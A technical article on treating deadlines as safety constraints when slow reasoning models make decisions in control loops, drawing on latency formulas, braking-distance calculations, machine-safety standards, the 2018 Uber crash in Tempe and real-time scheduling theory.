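# Deadlines as safety constraints for slow reasoning models in control loops

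## Control loops, reasoning models and deadlines: the basic terms

A control loop is the repeated cycle in which a system senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts. Antilock brakes, autopilots and robots all run control loops, and most of them decide with short programs whose running time engineers can bound in advance. Some developers now use reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate thinking before they answer, to make some of the decisions. A reasoning model can handle situations that nobody programmed for, but it takes seconds or minutes to answer, and its surroundings keep changing in the meantime.

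A delivery robot rolls down a hospital corridor at 1 metre per second. Its camera takes ten images a second, and its control loop restarts with each new image, so the loop has a period of 100 milliseconds (ms). One image shows a person stepping out of a doorway. A vision program takes 60 ms to detect the person, and a planning program takes another 20 ms to choose braking over swerving. The time from the image to the finished decision is the latency. Here it is 80 ms, during which the robot rolls 8 cm. The motor controller then reverses the current in the wheels. This is the actuation, the point at which a decision takes effect. The effect is physical for a robot and digital for a software agent, which might send a payment or delete a file.

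Period and latency are separate quantities. If the robot worked on several images at once, it could still issue ten commands a second with a latency of 300 ms, but it would brake 22 cm later.

*Real-Time Computing*, a 1994 survey by Shin and Ramanathan, describes the same cycle in a car. A program reads the pressure on the brake pedal and the speed of each wheel, works out whether a wheel has locked, and moves the brake valves. If it does this too late, the car is likely to spin. A decision's deadline is the latest time at which it can still have its intended effect. The delivery robot's deadline follows from its speed, its braking distance and its distance to the person.

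Engineers call a system with such deadlines a real-time system. *Real-time systems*, an IEEE overview, defines a result that misses its deadline as incorrect, even if its logic is sound. A real-time system needs timing predictable enough to guarantee its schedule, whether it is fast or slow. Reasoning models have trouble with both speed and predictability because of how they produce an answer.

### How a reasoning model arrives at an answer

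Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Towards Resource-Efficient Serverless LLM Inference with SLINFER*, a 2025 paper, divides this work into two stages. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first output token. In the second, decoding, it adds one token per pass until the output is complete. Each token depends on those before it, so longer outputs take longer to generate.

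An ordinary language model starts its answer immediately, whereas a reasoning model writes out its thinking first. A reasoning model may try a plan, find a mistake and start over before it answers. Each thinking token takes as long to generate as an answer token. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to respond, as distinct from the computation used to train it.

More reasoning often improves a model's results. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 web and game tasks in which the situation changes by itself. In a version where the simulated world was frozen while the model was thinking, all six models compared succeeded more often with high reasoning effort than with low. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, completed 58% of the tasks with high effort and 42% with low.

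Developers can influence how long a model thinks in two ways. One is an effort setting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has five levels, from low to max, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a report from DeepLearning.AI. The setting is only a request, and the length of the thinking still varies from case to case. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) gave 1,200 simulated laboratory decisions to Claude Haiku 5.5 with thinking on at low effort. More than 500 answers used no thinking tokens, while others used over 400 tokens.

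The other means is a thinking budget, which caps the tokens or time a model may spend thinking. Telling the model about the time limit does not have the same effect. Tang and colleagues' tasks included Gomoku, a board game, with 10 seconds for each move. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at high effort, noted the limit in its thinking but kept re-checking coordinates. Its first decision took 1,501 tokens and 12.52 seconds, so the move clock ran out.

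### Estimating the latency

Three numbers give a usable estimate of how long an answer takes:

latency = t₀ + n/r

Here t₀ is the wait for the first token, n the number of tokens in the whole output, thinking included, and r the speed in tokens per second once the output has begun. The wait t₀ covers more than computation. In the definition that *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) uses, it runs from the moment the request goes out and includes both the queue at the server and the prefill. (Strictly the second term is (n − 1)/r, since the first token has already arrived. With a thousand tokens nobody will notice.)

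Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on one graphics processor that was handling eight requests at once. On average, the first token of a thinking answer came 1.95 seconds after the request, the answer ran to 1,359 tokens, and the speed was 35.8 tokens per second. The estimate is therefore 1.95 + 1,359/35.8, or about 39.9 seconds. The measured average was 39.4 seconds; the formula is for single answers, so it is slightly off when applied to averages. The delivery robot would have rolled about 39 metres in that time. With thinking switched off, the same model answered in seven tokens, and the answer arrived after 2.6 seconds, most of which was t₀.

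Then the researchers raised the number of simultaneous requests to 56. The thinking answers grew only slightly, to 1,430 tokens on average, but t₀ rose to 9.33 seconds and the speed fell to 17.4 tokens per second. The average answer now took 87 seconds, because other requests on the same machine had more than doubled the latency.

Rearranged, the formula gives the maximum output length for a given deadline. If the answer must arrive within a time s of sending the request, n can be at most r(s − t₀). With s = 10 seconds, the lightly loaded server can produce about 290 tokens and the busy one about a dozen, which is enough for a short answer without any thinking.

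Published speed figures do not always match the terms in the formula. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, defines output speed in its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* as tokens divided by the full duration of the request. That duration already includes the wait for the first token, so adding t₀ counts the wait twice. For Claude Fable 5.1 at low effort, Artificial Analysis' *All Releases* lists 2.27 seconds to the first *answer* token. This figure includes the thinking time, so it is not t₀.

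Control depends on how long the model takes to finish its answer, because half a braking decision is of little use. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems*, a 2025 paper, calls this measure time to last token and recommends it for uses in which a partial answer is of little help.

It also matters when the clock starts. *Real Time Concepts and Terms*, lecture notes from Florida State University, lists "latency" and "deadline" among the terms that different authors define differently. Barazandeh and colleagues timed one set of decisions from the sending of the request and another from the moment the measurement became available. In the second set, preparing the request and spacing out the calls took a median of 4.6 seconds before the model received anything. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, that delay alone made at least 96.5% of the answers late, whether or not the model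 was thinking. For safety, the clock should start when the measurement becomes available, because the controlled process keeps running from then on.

### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

Deadlines differ in what happens to someone who misses them. Shin and Ramanathan sort them into three kinds by that cost.

A deadline is hard if missing it can be catastrophic, so a late result counts as a system failure. An antilock brake has a hard deadline. Before such a system is put into use, its designers want proof that the program will always finish in time. For that they need its worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long the program can take on any input.

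A firm deadline makes a late result worthless, but missing it does only limited damage. Barazandeh and colleagues describe an agent that supervises optical fibre production and must decide after each measurement whether to accept the sample, reject it or keep tuning. The next step is due at a fixed time. If the agent has not answered by then, the system rejects the sample, which may waste good fibre. The researchers call this deadline hard because the system never uses a late answer, but by Shin and Ramanathan's definitions it is firm, because losing a sample is not a catastrophe.

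A result that misses a soft deadline is still useful, but its value falls gradually the later it arrives. *Real-Time Systems* (2008), in the Wiley Encyclopedia of Computer Science and Engineering, lists web queries as an example. A reply that comes a second late is still useful, but after a minute the user has probably left.

Whether a deadline is hard, firm or soft depends on the rest of the system, so the same program with the same running time can have any of the three. Suppose the delivery robot's vision program checks whether a person is in the way. If nothing else on the robot can stop it, the deadline is hard. If a laser scanner independently cuts the motors whenever something comes too close, the deadline is firm, because a late answer is useless but only leaves the robot stopped unnecessarily. If the robot instead slows to a crawl at any movement and uses the program only to decide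 when to speed up again, the deadline is soft, because each second of delay adds a second of slow travel.

Lipari and Palopoli (2015), in *Real-Time scheduling*, argue for this view from control engineering. They write that the consequences of a missed deadline depend on what the application requires and on how the software handles lateness. In a common design, the control program leaves its command in a buffer that the actuators read at fixed times. If the program is late, the actuators repeat the previous command. One repetition may do no harm, but the system can become unstable if misses happen too often or too many times in a row. Distinguishing a tolerable miss from a dangerous one requires analysing the whole machine, including its physics.

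The Wiley Encyclopedia of Computer Science and Engineering recounts that during the Apollo 11 landing, the lunar module's guidance computer could not keep up with incoming radar data and missed deadlines in what everyone regarded as a hard real-time system. The misses were not fatal, and the computer's scheduler adjusted. This is encouraging for designers who want to put a slow component into a fast system, because they can change the consequences of a late answer without making the answer faster, provided they build in the margin beforehand.

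### How far apart the time scales are

Motor control works in milliseconds. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the robot maker Figure, describes a humanoid with three layers of control. The lowest keeps the body balanced and sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. Above it, a neural network turns camera images and touch into target positions for the joints 200 times a second. A slower layer on top interprets the scene and the spoken task, such as carrying bowls to a counter, and passes goals down.

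Many robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. These models are slower than motor controllers, and their speed depends heavily on where they run. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined measured computing times with assumed network delays for one such model, π0.5. Latency was 37.8 ms on a dedicated nearby server reached over WiFi, 72.8 ms on a computer on board the robot, and 217.9 ms on a more powerful processor in a distant data centre, where the network delay outweighed the faster computing. *UniFS* (2026) reports that large vision-language-action models complete only 1 to 10 full cycles per second, or one every 100 ms to 1 second, and describes this as far too slow for stable control in changing surroundings.

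These models can keep a robot moving because each answer contains a short sequence of movements. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the robot executed a movement every 50 ms and could continue an earlier sequence while the model computed the next one.

Models that reason in words are even slower. In the games that Tang and colleagues used, human players acted every 0.87 seconds on average and the AI agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds.

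| What happens | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One command to a humanoid's joints | 1 ms | Figure |
| One set of joint targets from camera and touch | 5 ms | Figure |
| One answer from a vision-language-action model | 38–218 ms | Wen and colleagues |
| Mean gap between a human player's actions in a game | 0.87 s | Tang and colleagues |
| Mean gap between an AI agent's actions in the same games | 2.9–11.1 s | Tang and colleagues |
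| One thinking answer from Qwen3-8B, light load | 39 s | Barazandeh and colleagues |
| The same under heavy load | 87 s | Barazandeh and colleagues |

The first two rows are periods and the others are latencies or gaps between actions, so the comparison is rough, but the differences are so large that this matters little. The humanoid's joints receive about 39,000 commands during one 39-second answer, and would still receive nearly 4,000 if the server were ten times as fast.

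Some processes are slower than a walking robot. Barazandeh and colleagues mention a chemical reaction that a laboratory must stop after 35 seconds. A reasoning model can sometimes answer within that time, but not always, so the system needs a fallback, a preset action that it executes when no valid answer arrives in time. Ideally the fallback leads to a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm, such as a delivery robot at a standstill with its brakes on.

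A corridor robot can reach such a state quickly, unlike an aircraft in flight. How much a model's lateness matters therefore depends on the process, the deadline and what the machine does while it waits. A designer has to decide when a slow model may have authority over a fast process, meaning that its answer determines what the actuators do.

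## Where a deadline comes from, and when a correct answer is too late

The delivery robot's deadline depended on its speed, its brakes and its distance from the person. A faster computer would have made the deadline easier to meet without changing it. In *Derivation and Application of Hard Deadlines for Real-Time Control Systems*, Shin and Kim (1992) complained that engineers usually take a hard deadline as given, without a precise definition or a method for deriving it. Shin and Kim supplied both, starting from the machine under control.

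### The longest delay a machine can survive

In Shin and Kim's model, a computer reads its sensors at regular intervals, the sampling periods, and sends out a command after each reading. As in the buffer design that Lipari and Palopoli describe, the old command stays in force if the computer is late. Too long a delay can make the system unstable, meaning that small deviations grow instead of dying away, or it can carry the system out of the set of states in which it has to stay. Shin and Kim call either outcome a dynamic failure. The hard deadline is the delay beyond which a dynamic failure occurs. For the second kind of failure they write it as

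D(x₀) = sup { N : φ(k, k₀, x₀, u(k − N)) ∈ X_A }

Here x₀ is the state of the system at time k₀, u(k − N) is a command N sampling periods old, φ is the state the system reaches by time k under such commands, and X_A is the set of allowed states. D is the longest delay at which the system still stays within the allowed states.

A state must meet two conditions to be allowed. First, nothing has gone wrong yet; Shin and Kim's example of a violation is an airliner flying upside down. Second, suitable commands can still bring the system to its goal. A system can therefore miss its hard deadline before anything has visibly gone wrong. For example, a car heading for a cliff edge two metres away at 20 m/s is undamaged, but no command can save it.

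In one of Shin and Kim's examples, a controller tries to keep a single number, the error, at zero. Without control, the error grows by 5% per sampling period. The controller sends a correction proportional to the error, which reduces the error to about 40% of its original size within one period. If no new command follows, the actuators keep applying the same correction. The error passes zero and reaches −22% of its original size after two periods, −88% after three and −157% after four. If a new command arrives only every fourth period, the error gets larger each time, and Shin and Kim put the hard deadline at four periods. The correction was right for the measured error and did harm only because it stayed in force too long.

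The same method gives a hard deadline of 8 seconds for a satellite that has to keep its orientation, with a new command due every second. Qwen3-8B's short answers, which took 2.6 seconds on average on a lightly loaded server, would meet that deadline, but its 39-second thinking answers would not.

The deadline also changes with the state of the system. Shin and Kim calculated it for a body that moves along a line, with limits on its position, speed and acceleration, and has 38 sampling periods left to reach its target. In some states where the body was moving towards the target, it could go up to 24 periods without a new command, but when it was standing still or moving away, the limit was between 1 and 10 periods. For a robot among obstacles, they treat each obstacle as a region the robot may not enter, and the deadline is the time until the old command carries the robot into one.

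### A deadline for braking

For a vehicle and an obstacle, the calculation fits on one line. Suppose a vehicle travels at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d, and its brakes can slow it at a rate a. Once it brakes, it needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Before that, during a latency D, it rolls on at full speed and covers the distance vD. The two together may not exceed d, so the longest permissible latency is

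D = (d − v²/2a) / v

The following values are for an obstacle at 40 m and braking at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Speed | Braking distance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 7.1 m | 3.3 s |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 16.1 m | 1.6 s |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 28.6 m | 0.6 s |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 64.3 m | −0.8 s |

In the last row, the vehicle should have started braking 0.8 seconds and 24 m earlier, so even an answer that took a microsecond would be too late.

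Higher speed shortens the deadline because the vehicle covers the available distance sooner and needs more of it for braking. Poor grip shortens it too. If rain halves the braking deceleration to 3.5 m/s², the deadline at 15 m/s falls from 1.6 to 0.5 seconds, even though the software and computer are the same.

D has to cover every step from the camera image to the brakes. At 10 m/s, even if the camera and brakes took no time, Qwen3-8B on its lightly loaded server could write only about 48 tokens before the deadline. At 15 m/s, the deadline would pass before the first token arrived.

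Solving the equation for v gives the highest speed at which a given latency is still safe. For 30 seconds of thinking and 40 m of clear road, that speed is 1.3 m/s. A vehicle can therefore gain thinking time by slowing down. *HetSched* (2022), a paper on scheduling the computations inside autonomous vehicles, similarly defines a vehicle's maximum safe speed by the heaviest task load under which it still meets every critical deadline. That speed depends on how crowded the surroundings are, because a street with many crosswalks produces more urgent tasks.

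The formula for a deadline depends on the job. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Efficient Adaptive System Reconfiguration for Dynamic Deadlines in Autonomous Driving*, give one that suits trucks driving in a convoy. It limits how far a vehicle may travel between sensing and actuation. With a limit of 20 m and a maximum acceleration of 2.5 m/s², the deadline is 4 seconds from a standstill, 1.7 seconds at 10 m/s and 0.9 seconds at 20 m/s. The researchers used the longer deadlines at low speed to run the processor more slowly, which cut its energy use by up to 46%.

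When the vehicle sped up, the deadline shrank, but the programs could not switch to their faster schedule without extra delay, so the designers had to reserve a margin for it. The same problem can arise with a reasoning model on a much larger scale. A vehicle can speed up, slow down and meet a new obstacle several times during one 39-second answer, so the deadline that applied when the model started may be very different from the one that applies when it finishes.

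### How safety standards write the same limit

Someone who installs an industrial robot cannot know when a person will walk up to it. Machine safety engineers therefore turn the calculation around: they take the response time of the machine as given and derive the distance. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), better known by its number, ISO 13855, defines the separation distance as the minimum distance between the place where a sensor triggers and the hazard zone. It has to be large enough that nobody can reach the hazard before it has ceased. The formula is

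S = K·T + D_DS + Z

K is the speed at which a person approaches. T is the overall response time, from when the sensor triggers until the machine is safe. D_DS (unrelated to the deadline D) is how far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor before triggering it, and Z is an extra distance to allow for factors such as measurement errors.

DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers, works through an example with a robot under a ceiling-mounted sensor. A person walks at 1.6 m/s and the system responds in 0.3 seconds, so the distance walked before the system responds, K·T, is 48 cm. A forearm reaching through the detection zone adds 38.8 cm and the supplements add another 10.5 cm, so the sensor must trigger at least 97 cm from the hazard zone. If a reasoning model added 30 seconds to the response time, K·T would grow by 48 m and the robot would need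 an empty ring about 49 m wide.

ISO 13855 defines response time as a maximum, so an average thinking time cannot be used in this formula. The designer also cannot make up for a short distance with better decisions. If the required distance does not fit into the room, the standard calls for a different design.

Every calculated deadline depends on both physics and a decision about which events the machine has to handle. The 1.6 m/s figure is a walking speed, and ISO 13855 expressly excludes running, jumping and falling. Someone running at 4 m/s would cover the 97 cm in DGUV's example in about a quarter of a second, before the robot had stopped.

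ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for vehicle electronics, uses a fault tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), the vehicle must detect the fault and then reach a safe state in less time than this interval. Suppose a steering fault makes a car drift sideways at 0.5 m/s, and the next lane is 0.6 m away. The interval is 1.2 seconds. Detection in 0.2 seconds and correction in another 0.6 would leave 0.4 seconds, which is too short for a slow reasoning model to give a second opinion.

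The start of this interval is easier to identify than its end. Jones and colleagues point out that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the situation becomes hazardous. In the steering example, that could be when the tyre touches the line or only when another car is near. The researchers propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from distance, relative speed, visibility and other factors. The interval would end when the score passes a threshold, which someone still has to choose.

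A slow model also fits the standard badly. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the guideline to ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and excludes their nominal performance. A model that takes 30 seconds to answer a hard question has not malfunctioned. Designers can still use the interval by analogy if they measure it from when the hazard appears instead of from when a component fails.

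### Late, wrong, slow and stale

An answer is wrong if it would have failed even if applied immediately. It is late if it would have worked if applied immediately but arrives after the deadline. A slow answer has high latency but can still meet its deadline. An answer that takes 39 seconds is soon enough for choosing tomorrow's delivery route, but at 30 m/s with 40 m left, even the fastest answer is late.

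A stale answer is computed from an observation that no longer describes the world, and it isn't necessarily late. If a pedestrian turns back after 0.2 seconds, an order to swerve can arrive well before the deadline and already be stale. An order to brake for a concrete wall never goes stale, because the wall doesn't move, but it can easily come too late.

When judging a finished machine, a late answer counts as a wrong one. A controller has to produce the right action at the right time, and "brake" is not the right action once braking can no longer prevent the collision. The person in the corridor is hit whether the controller chose badly or answered too late. The IEEE overview's definition also counts a late result as incorrect.

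Counting late answers as wrong doesn't help an engineer design the machine, because the two failures need conflicting remedies. More thinking tends to make a reasoning model's answers less often wrong but more often late. An engineer who records both as "wrong" cannot tell from the failure rate whether to raise or lower the thinking budget. A test that pauses the environment while the model thinks, like the frozen version of Tang and colleagues' tasks, reveals only the wrong answers.

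A late answer is also much easier to detect than a wrong one. A timer can trigger a fallback if no answer has arrived by the deadline, and this doesn't require knowing the right answer. A designer can also fix lateness without changing the answer, for instance by using better brakes or a longer-range sensor to allow a later deadline.

A companion paper, *Hard Deadlines in Real-Time Control Systems* (Shin and Kim, 1992), modelled missing updates and wrong commands separately. When the computer detects its own fault, it stops updating and the old command stays in force. When it doesn't detect the fault, it sends wrong commands. In the paper's example, the hard deadline was six sampling periods if the computer detected every fault immediately. It dropped to five if one fault in ten went undetected and produced commands that were, on average, four times too large and in the wrong direction.

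Another objection is that lateness, though a problem of its own, is something designers can trade off against accuracy, energy and money rather than a constraint. A little more delay may be worth a much better decision. Much of control engineering does work this way. Shin and Kim describe a computer whose hard deadline is three sampling periods, so one or two missed updates cause no failure. They warn that engineers who ignore such tolerance will overestimate how often the system fails.

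The braking example shows how far this view holds. If the vehicle begins to brake a time δ after its deadline, it runs out of road with the speed

v_impact = √(2avδ)

until δ reaches v/2a, at which point it hits the obstacle without having braked at all. At 15 m/s with 7 m/s² of braking, an answer that comes anywhere within the first 1.6 seconds prevents the collision, so a designer may spend that time on better decisions. An answer that is 0.1 seconds late means an impact at 4.6 m/s, and one that is 0.5 seconds late an impact at 10.2 m/s. After 1.07 seconds the impact is at the full 15 m/s.

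Delay does no harm up to the deadline and a great deal of harm immediately after it. Ten answers that come a second early do not make up for one that comes a second late, because the vehicle cannot save time from one decision for the next. Average latency is therefore a poor measure of safety. A weaker trade-off between speed and decision quality remains, since no designer can rule out every missed deadline and someone has to decide how probable a miss may be. Better decisions on average do not justify exceeding that limit.

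The same formula is also a reason not to treat the constraint too rigidly, because braking 0.1 seconds late is far better than not braking. Even when it is too late to avoid a collision, braking can still make it less severe, so a machine that throws away every late answer can turn a light impact into a fatal one.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the vehicle's records. The system contained no reasoning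 model, but it was designed to pause and check a decision before acting on it.

| Time before impact | Speed | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 19.8 m/s | vehicle | none; not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 s | 19.9 m/s | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 s | 20.0 m/s | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 s | 20.0 m/s | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | 20.0 m/s | alternately vehicle and unknown object | alternately along the next lane and stationary |
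| 2.6 s | 19.9 m/s | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 s | 19.9 m/s | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 19.6 m/s | unknown object | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 s | 19.3 m/s | bicycle | in the SUV's way |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing track of the object's steady movement across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

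At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of braking, or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³ (a rate called jerk). In an emergency, the system first withheld braking for one second while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but no alarm sounded. Uber had added the pause because it was concerned that false alarms would trigger violent manoeuvres.

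The danger was still there when the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. The system would have applied the maximum permitted braking if that could have prevented the collision. Because that braking would not have been enough, the system sounded an alarm and planned only a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down, possibly at a phone streaming a television show, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The SUV hit the pedestrian at 17.4 m/s (39 mph).

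Based on the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 22 m from the pedestrian when the system recognised the emergency. If it had immediately braked from 19.3 m/s at the system's limit of 7 m/s², it would have needed 26.6 m to stop, so it would still have hit the pedestrian, but at about 8 m/s instead of 17. The local police determined that the SUV could brake at 0.92 g (9.0 m/s²) on that road. At that rate it would have stopped in 20.7 m, about a metre and a half short of the pedestrian.

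That margin is too thin to rely on. The recorded speeds and the distances in the NTSB report disagree by nearly 2 m over the last four seconds, so the SUV might still have hit the pedestrian at walking pace. Both results also assume that the brakes reach full force instantly. Under the system's own jerk limit of 5 m/s³, they would have needed 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², which is more time than was left. Immediate braking within the jerk limit and the 7 m/s² limit would have lowered the impact speed only to between 13.5 and 15.5 m/s, depending on how much of the gentle slowing already under way for a planned turn is counted.

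The calculation is too pessimistic in another respect, because it treats the pedestrian as a stationary obstacle. With instant braking at 7 m/s², the SUV would have arrived 0.4 seconds later, enough time for a person walking at 1.6 m/s to cover 70 cm. Volvo simulated the crash with the SUV's factory-fitted emergency brake, which Uber had switched off while its own system was driving. The brake would have acted 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, the pedestrian walked clear of the SUV, and in the other three the impact speed was below 4.5 m/s (10 mph). The simulation assumed ideal sensors.

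The system first detected the pedestrian about 107 m away. If the brakes had reached full force instantly, it would have had roughly 4 seconds to begin braking at 7 m/s². Because braking force builds up slowly, it had about 3.3 seconds. The estimated deadline for stopping the SUV within the system's own limits was therefore a little over 2 seconds before impact. At that point, the system was treating the pedestrian as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

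(The NTSB also puts an attentive driver's last chance to stop at about 2 seconds before impact, for full braking at 0.92 g. It seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds that a full stop takes from the time to impact. But a car that brakes to a standstill covers only half the distance that it would have covered at constant speed, so by distance a driver's last chance came nearly a second later.)

Up to 1.2 seconds before impact, then, the software failed because its predictions were wrong, not because they were late. It revised its view of the pedestrian within tenths of a second. The errors used up the available time, so when the system correctly concluded that a collision was imminent, it was about a second too late for the braking its design permitted. A faster processor would not have helped, although the last decision, reviewed alone, would look like a late answer.

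For the next second, the system had the right conclusion but did not act on it, and the SUV covered nearly 19 of the remaining 22 m. Instant braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 8 m/s before the pause, but only to 16.7 m/s after it. The NTSB accepts that such a pause may be technically reasonable, because a developmental system produces false alarms. Yet Uber defined an emergency as beginning only when the system could no longer avoid the collision within its own braking limits. The check made during the pause therefore started after the deadline had passed, and the collision could be avoided only if the hazard went away or the operator stepped in. Even with the full grip of the road, any check before braking would have had to finish in about 0.08 seconds.

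The weak response after the pause was another error, this one in the design. The rule was not to brake hard once a collision was unavoidable, even though late braking still had some value.

This account covers only the software. The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause, and it listed Uber's poor safety risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

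Uber changed its software after the crash to address both the errors and the delay. The new software keeps an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and it accounts for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, this software recognised the pedestrian at 88 m and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. To reduce the delay, Uber removed the one-second pause, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed hard braking even when it would only make a collision less severe. Uber reported that removing the pause did not increase false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 11 m/s (25 mph), where a stop at 7 m/s² takes 9 m instead of 29 m.

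## What real-time scheduling theory guarantees

Once engineers have derived a deadline from the physics of a machine, they need to know whether its software will always meet it. Testing cannot establish this, because a rare combination of events may not come up in any test. Vardanega's lecture slides on real-time systems (University of Padua, 2009) give an example from the first flight of the Space Shuttle in April 1981. Despite all the testing beforehand, there was a brief overload while the computers were initialising. The chance of this happening was 1 in 67.

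Real-time scheduling theory lets engineers prove, before they switch a system on, that its programs will meet their deadlines. In its simplest form, the theory deals with several programs that share one processor. The programs are schedulable if each one meets its deadline every time it runs.

### Predictable rather than fast

Stankovic (1988), in *Misconceptions about real-time computing*, argued against several common beliefs about the field, including that real-time computing is the same as fast computing. Stankovic, Son and Hansson (1999), in *Misconceptions About Real-Time Databases*, illustrate the difference with two database operations, A and B. A has locked some data when B arrives, and B needs the same data and has an earlier deadline. An ordinary database finishes A first, so B is late. A real-time database aborts A, runs B and then restarts A, so both meet their deadlines even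 though the same hardware does more work by repeating part of A.

A real-time system has to meet every deadline, so a low average response time is not enough. Faster hardware reduces a reasoning model's average response time but does not limit how long its slowest response can take.

A guarantee also applies only if its assumptions are true. *What is Predictability for Real-Time Systems?* (Stankovic and Ramamritham, 1990) calls a system predictable if it can be shown to meet its requirements under stated assumptions, such as those about failures and workloads.

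### Tasks and their worst-case execution times

Scheduling theory describes each program, or task, by three numbers. The worst-case execution time C is an upper bound on how long one run takes, not counting interruptions by other tasks. The period T is the time between consecutive requests for the task. The deadline D is the time allowed between a request and the end of its run. In the simplest model D equals T, so each run must finish before the next request arrives.

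To find C, engineers look for the slowest path through the program. Suppose the delivery robot checks every point its laser scanner returns. The scanner never returns more than 200 points, each check takes at most 0.05 ms, and the rest of the program takes at most 1 ms, so C is 11 ms. Without the limit of 200 points, there would be no bound. Engineers cannot use the longest measured time as C, because their tests may have missed the slowest path.

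Hardware features such as caches make a task's worst-case execution time harder to calculate. A cache is a small, fast memory, and a processor reads data much faster if the cache holds a copy. Stankovic and Ramamritham describe designers who leave caches out of a system so that they can calculate the worst case. Most modern processors have caches and other features that make running times vary. Lipari and Palopoli write that a task's worst-case execution time can be orders of magnitude longer than its average. When the gap is that large, a designer who reserves enough time for the worst case leaves the processor idle most of the time.

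### How much work a processor can guarantee

Each task uses a share C/T of the processor, so a task that takes 2 ms every 10 ms uses 20%. The load is the sum of these shares. If it exceeds 100%, some task will eventually miss a deadline. At 100% or below, whether all tasks meet their deadlines depends on the order in which the processor runs them.

In *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*, Liu and Layland (1973) analysed two ways of choosing the order in which tasks run. Both use preemption, which means that a higher-priority task interrupts the running task, which continues later.

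Rate-monotonic scheduling gives each task a fixed priority, and the shorter the period, the higher the priority. Liu and Layland proved that if any fixed priorities meet all the deadlines, these do too. They also proved that n tasks always meet their deadlines if the load is no higher than

n(2^(1/n) − 1)

This limit is 100% for one task, 83% for two and 78% for three. As n grows, it approaches ln 2, or about 69%.

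Two tasks are enough to show why the limit is below 100%. Suppose a fast task needs 41 ms every 100 ms and a slow task needs 59 ms every 141 ms, a load of about 83%. If both requests arrive together, the fast task runs first for 41 ms and the slow one finishes at 100 ms, just as the fast task's next request arrives. If the slow task needs 60 ms instead, the fast task interrupts it with 1 ms of work left, and it finishes at 142 ms, which is 42 ms later than before and 1 ms past its deadline.

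Earliest-deadline-first scheduling avoids this by always running the task with the nearest current deadline, so priorities change over time. In the example, the slow task's deadline at 141 ms comes before the fast task's next deadline at 200 ms, so the slow task keeps the processor and finishes at 101 ms. Liu and Layland proved that this method meets every deadline if and only if the load is at most 100%. In outline, they show that the processor has no idle time before a first missed deadline, so the tasks must have demanded more processing time than had passed. This cannot happen at a load of 100% or less.

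Many systems still use fixed priorities, partly because a task that runs longer than its estimated C can then delay only tasks with lower priority. Under earliest-deadline-first scheduling, it can delay any of them. Lipari and Palopoli give an example with three tasks and a load of 98.3%, in which one task sometimes needs two units of time instead of the planned one. All three tasks then miss deadlines under earliest-deadline-first scheduling. A designer who adds a reasoning model to a processor's work would therefore have good reason to give it the lowest priority.

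### Calculating the worst response time

Tasks that exceed the rate-monotonic limit may still be schedulable. Audsley, Burns and colleagues (1993), in *Applying New Scheduling Theory to Static Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling*, give a more exact method, response-time analysis. It builds on another result of Liu and Layland's: a task takes longest to finish if its request arrives together with requests for all the tasks of higher priority. The worst response time r is then

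r = C + B + Σ ⌈r/Tⱼ⌉ Cⱼ

B is the longest time a lower-priority task can block this one, for instance by locking data that both need. The sum covers every higher-priority task j. The term ⌈r/Tⱼ⌉, which is r/Tⱼ rounded up, is the number of times task j runs before this one has finished. The task is schedulable if r is no greater than D. Because r appears on both sides of the equation, engineers start with r = 0 on the right and substitute each result back in until it stops changing.

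Suppose the delivery robot runs three tasks on one processor, and none of them blocks another.

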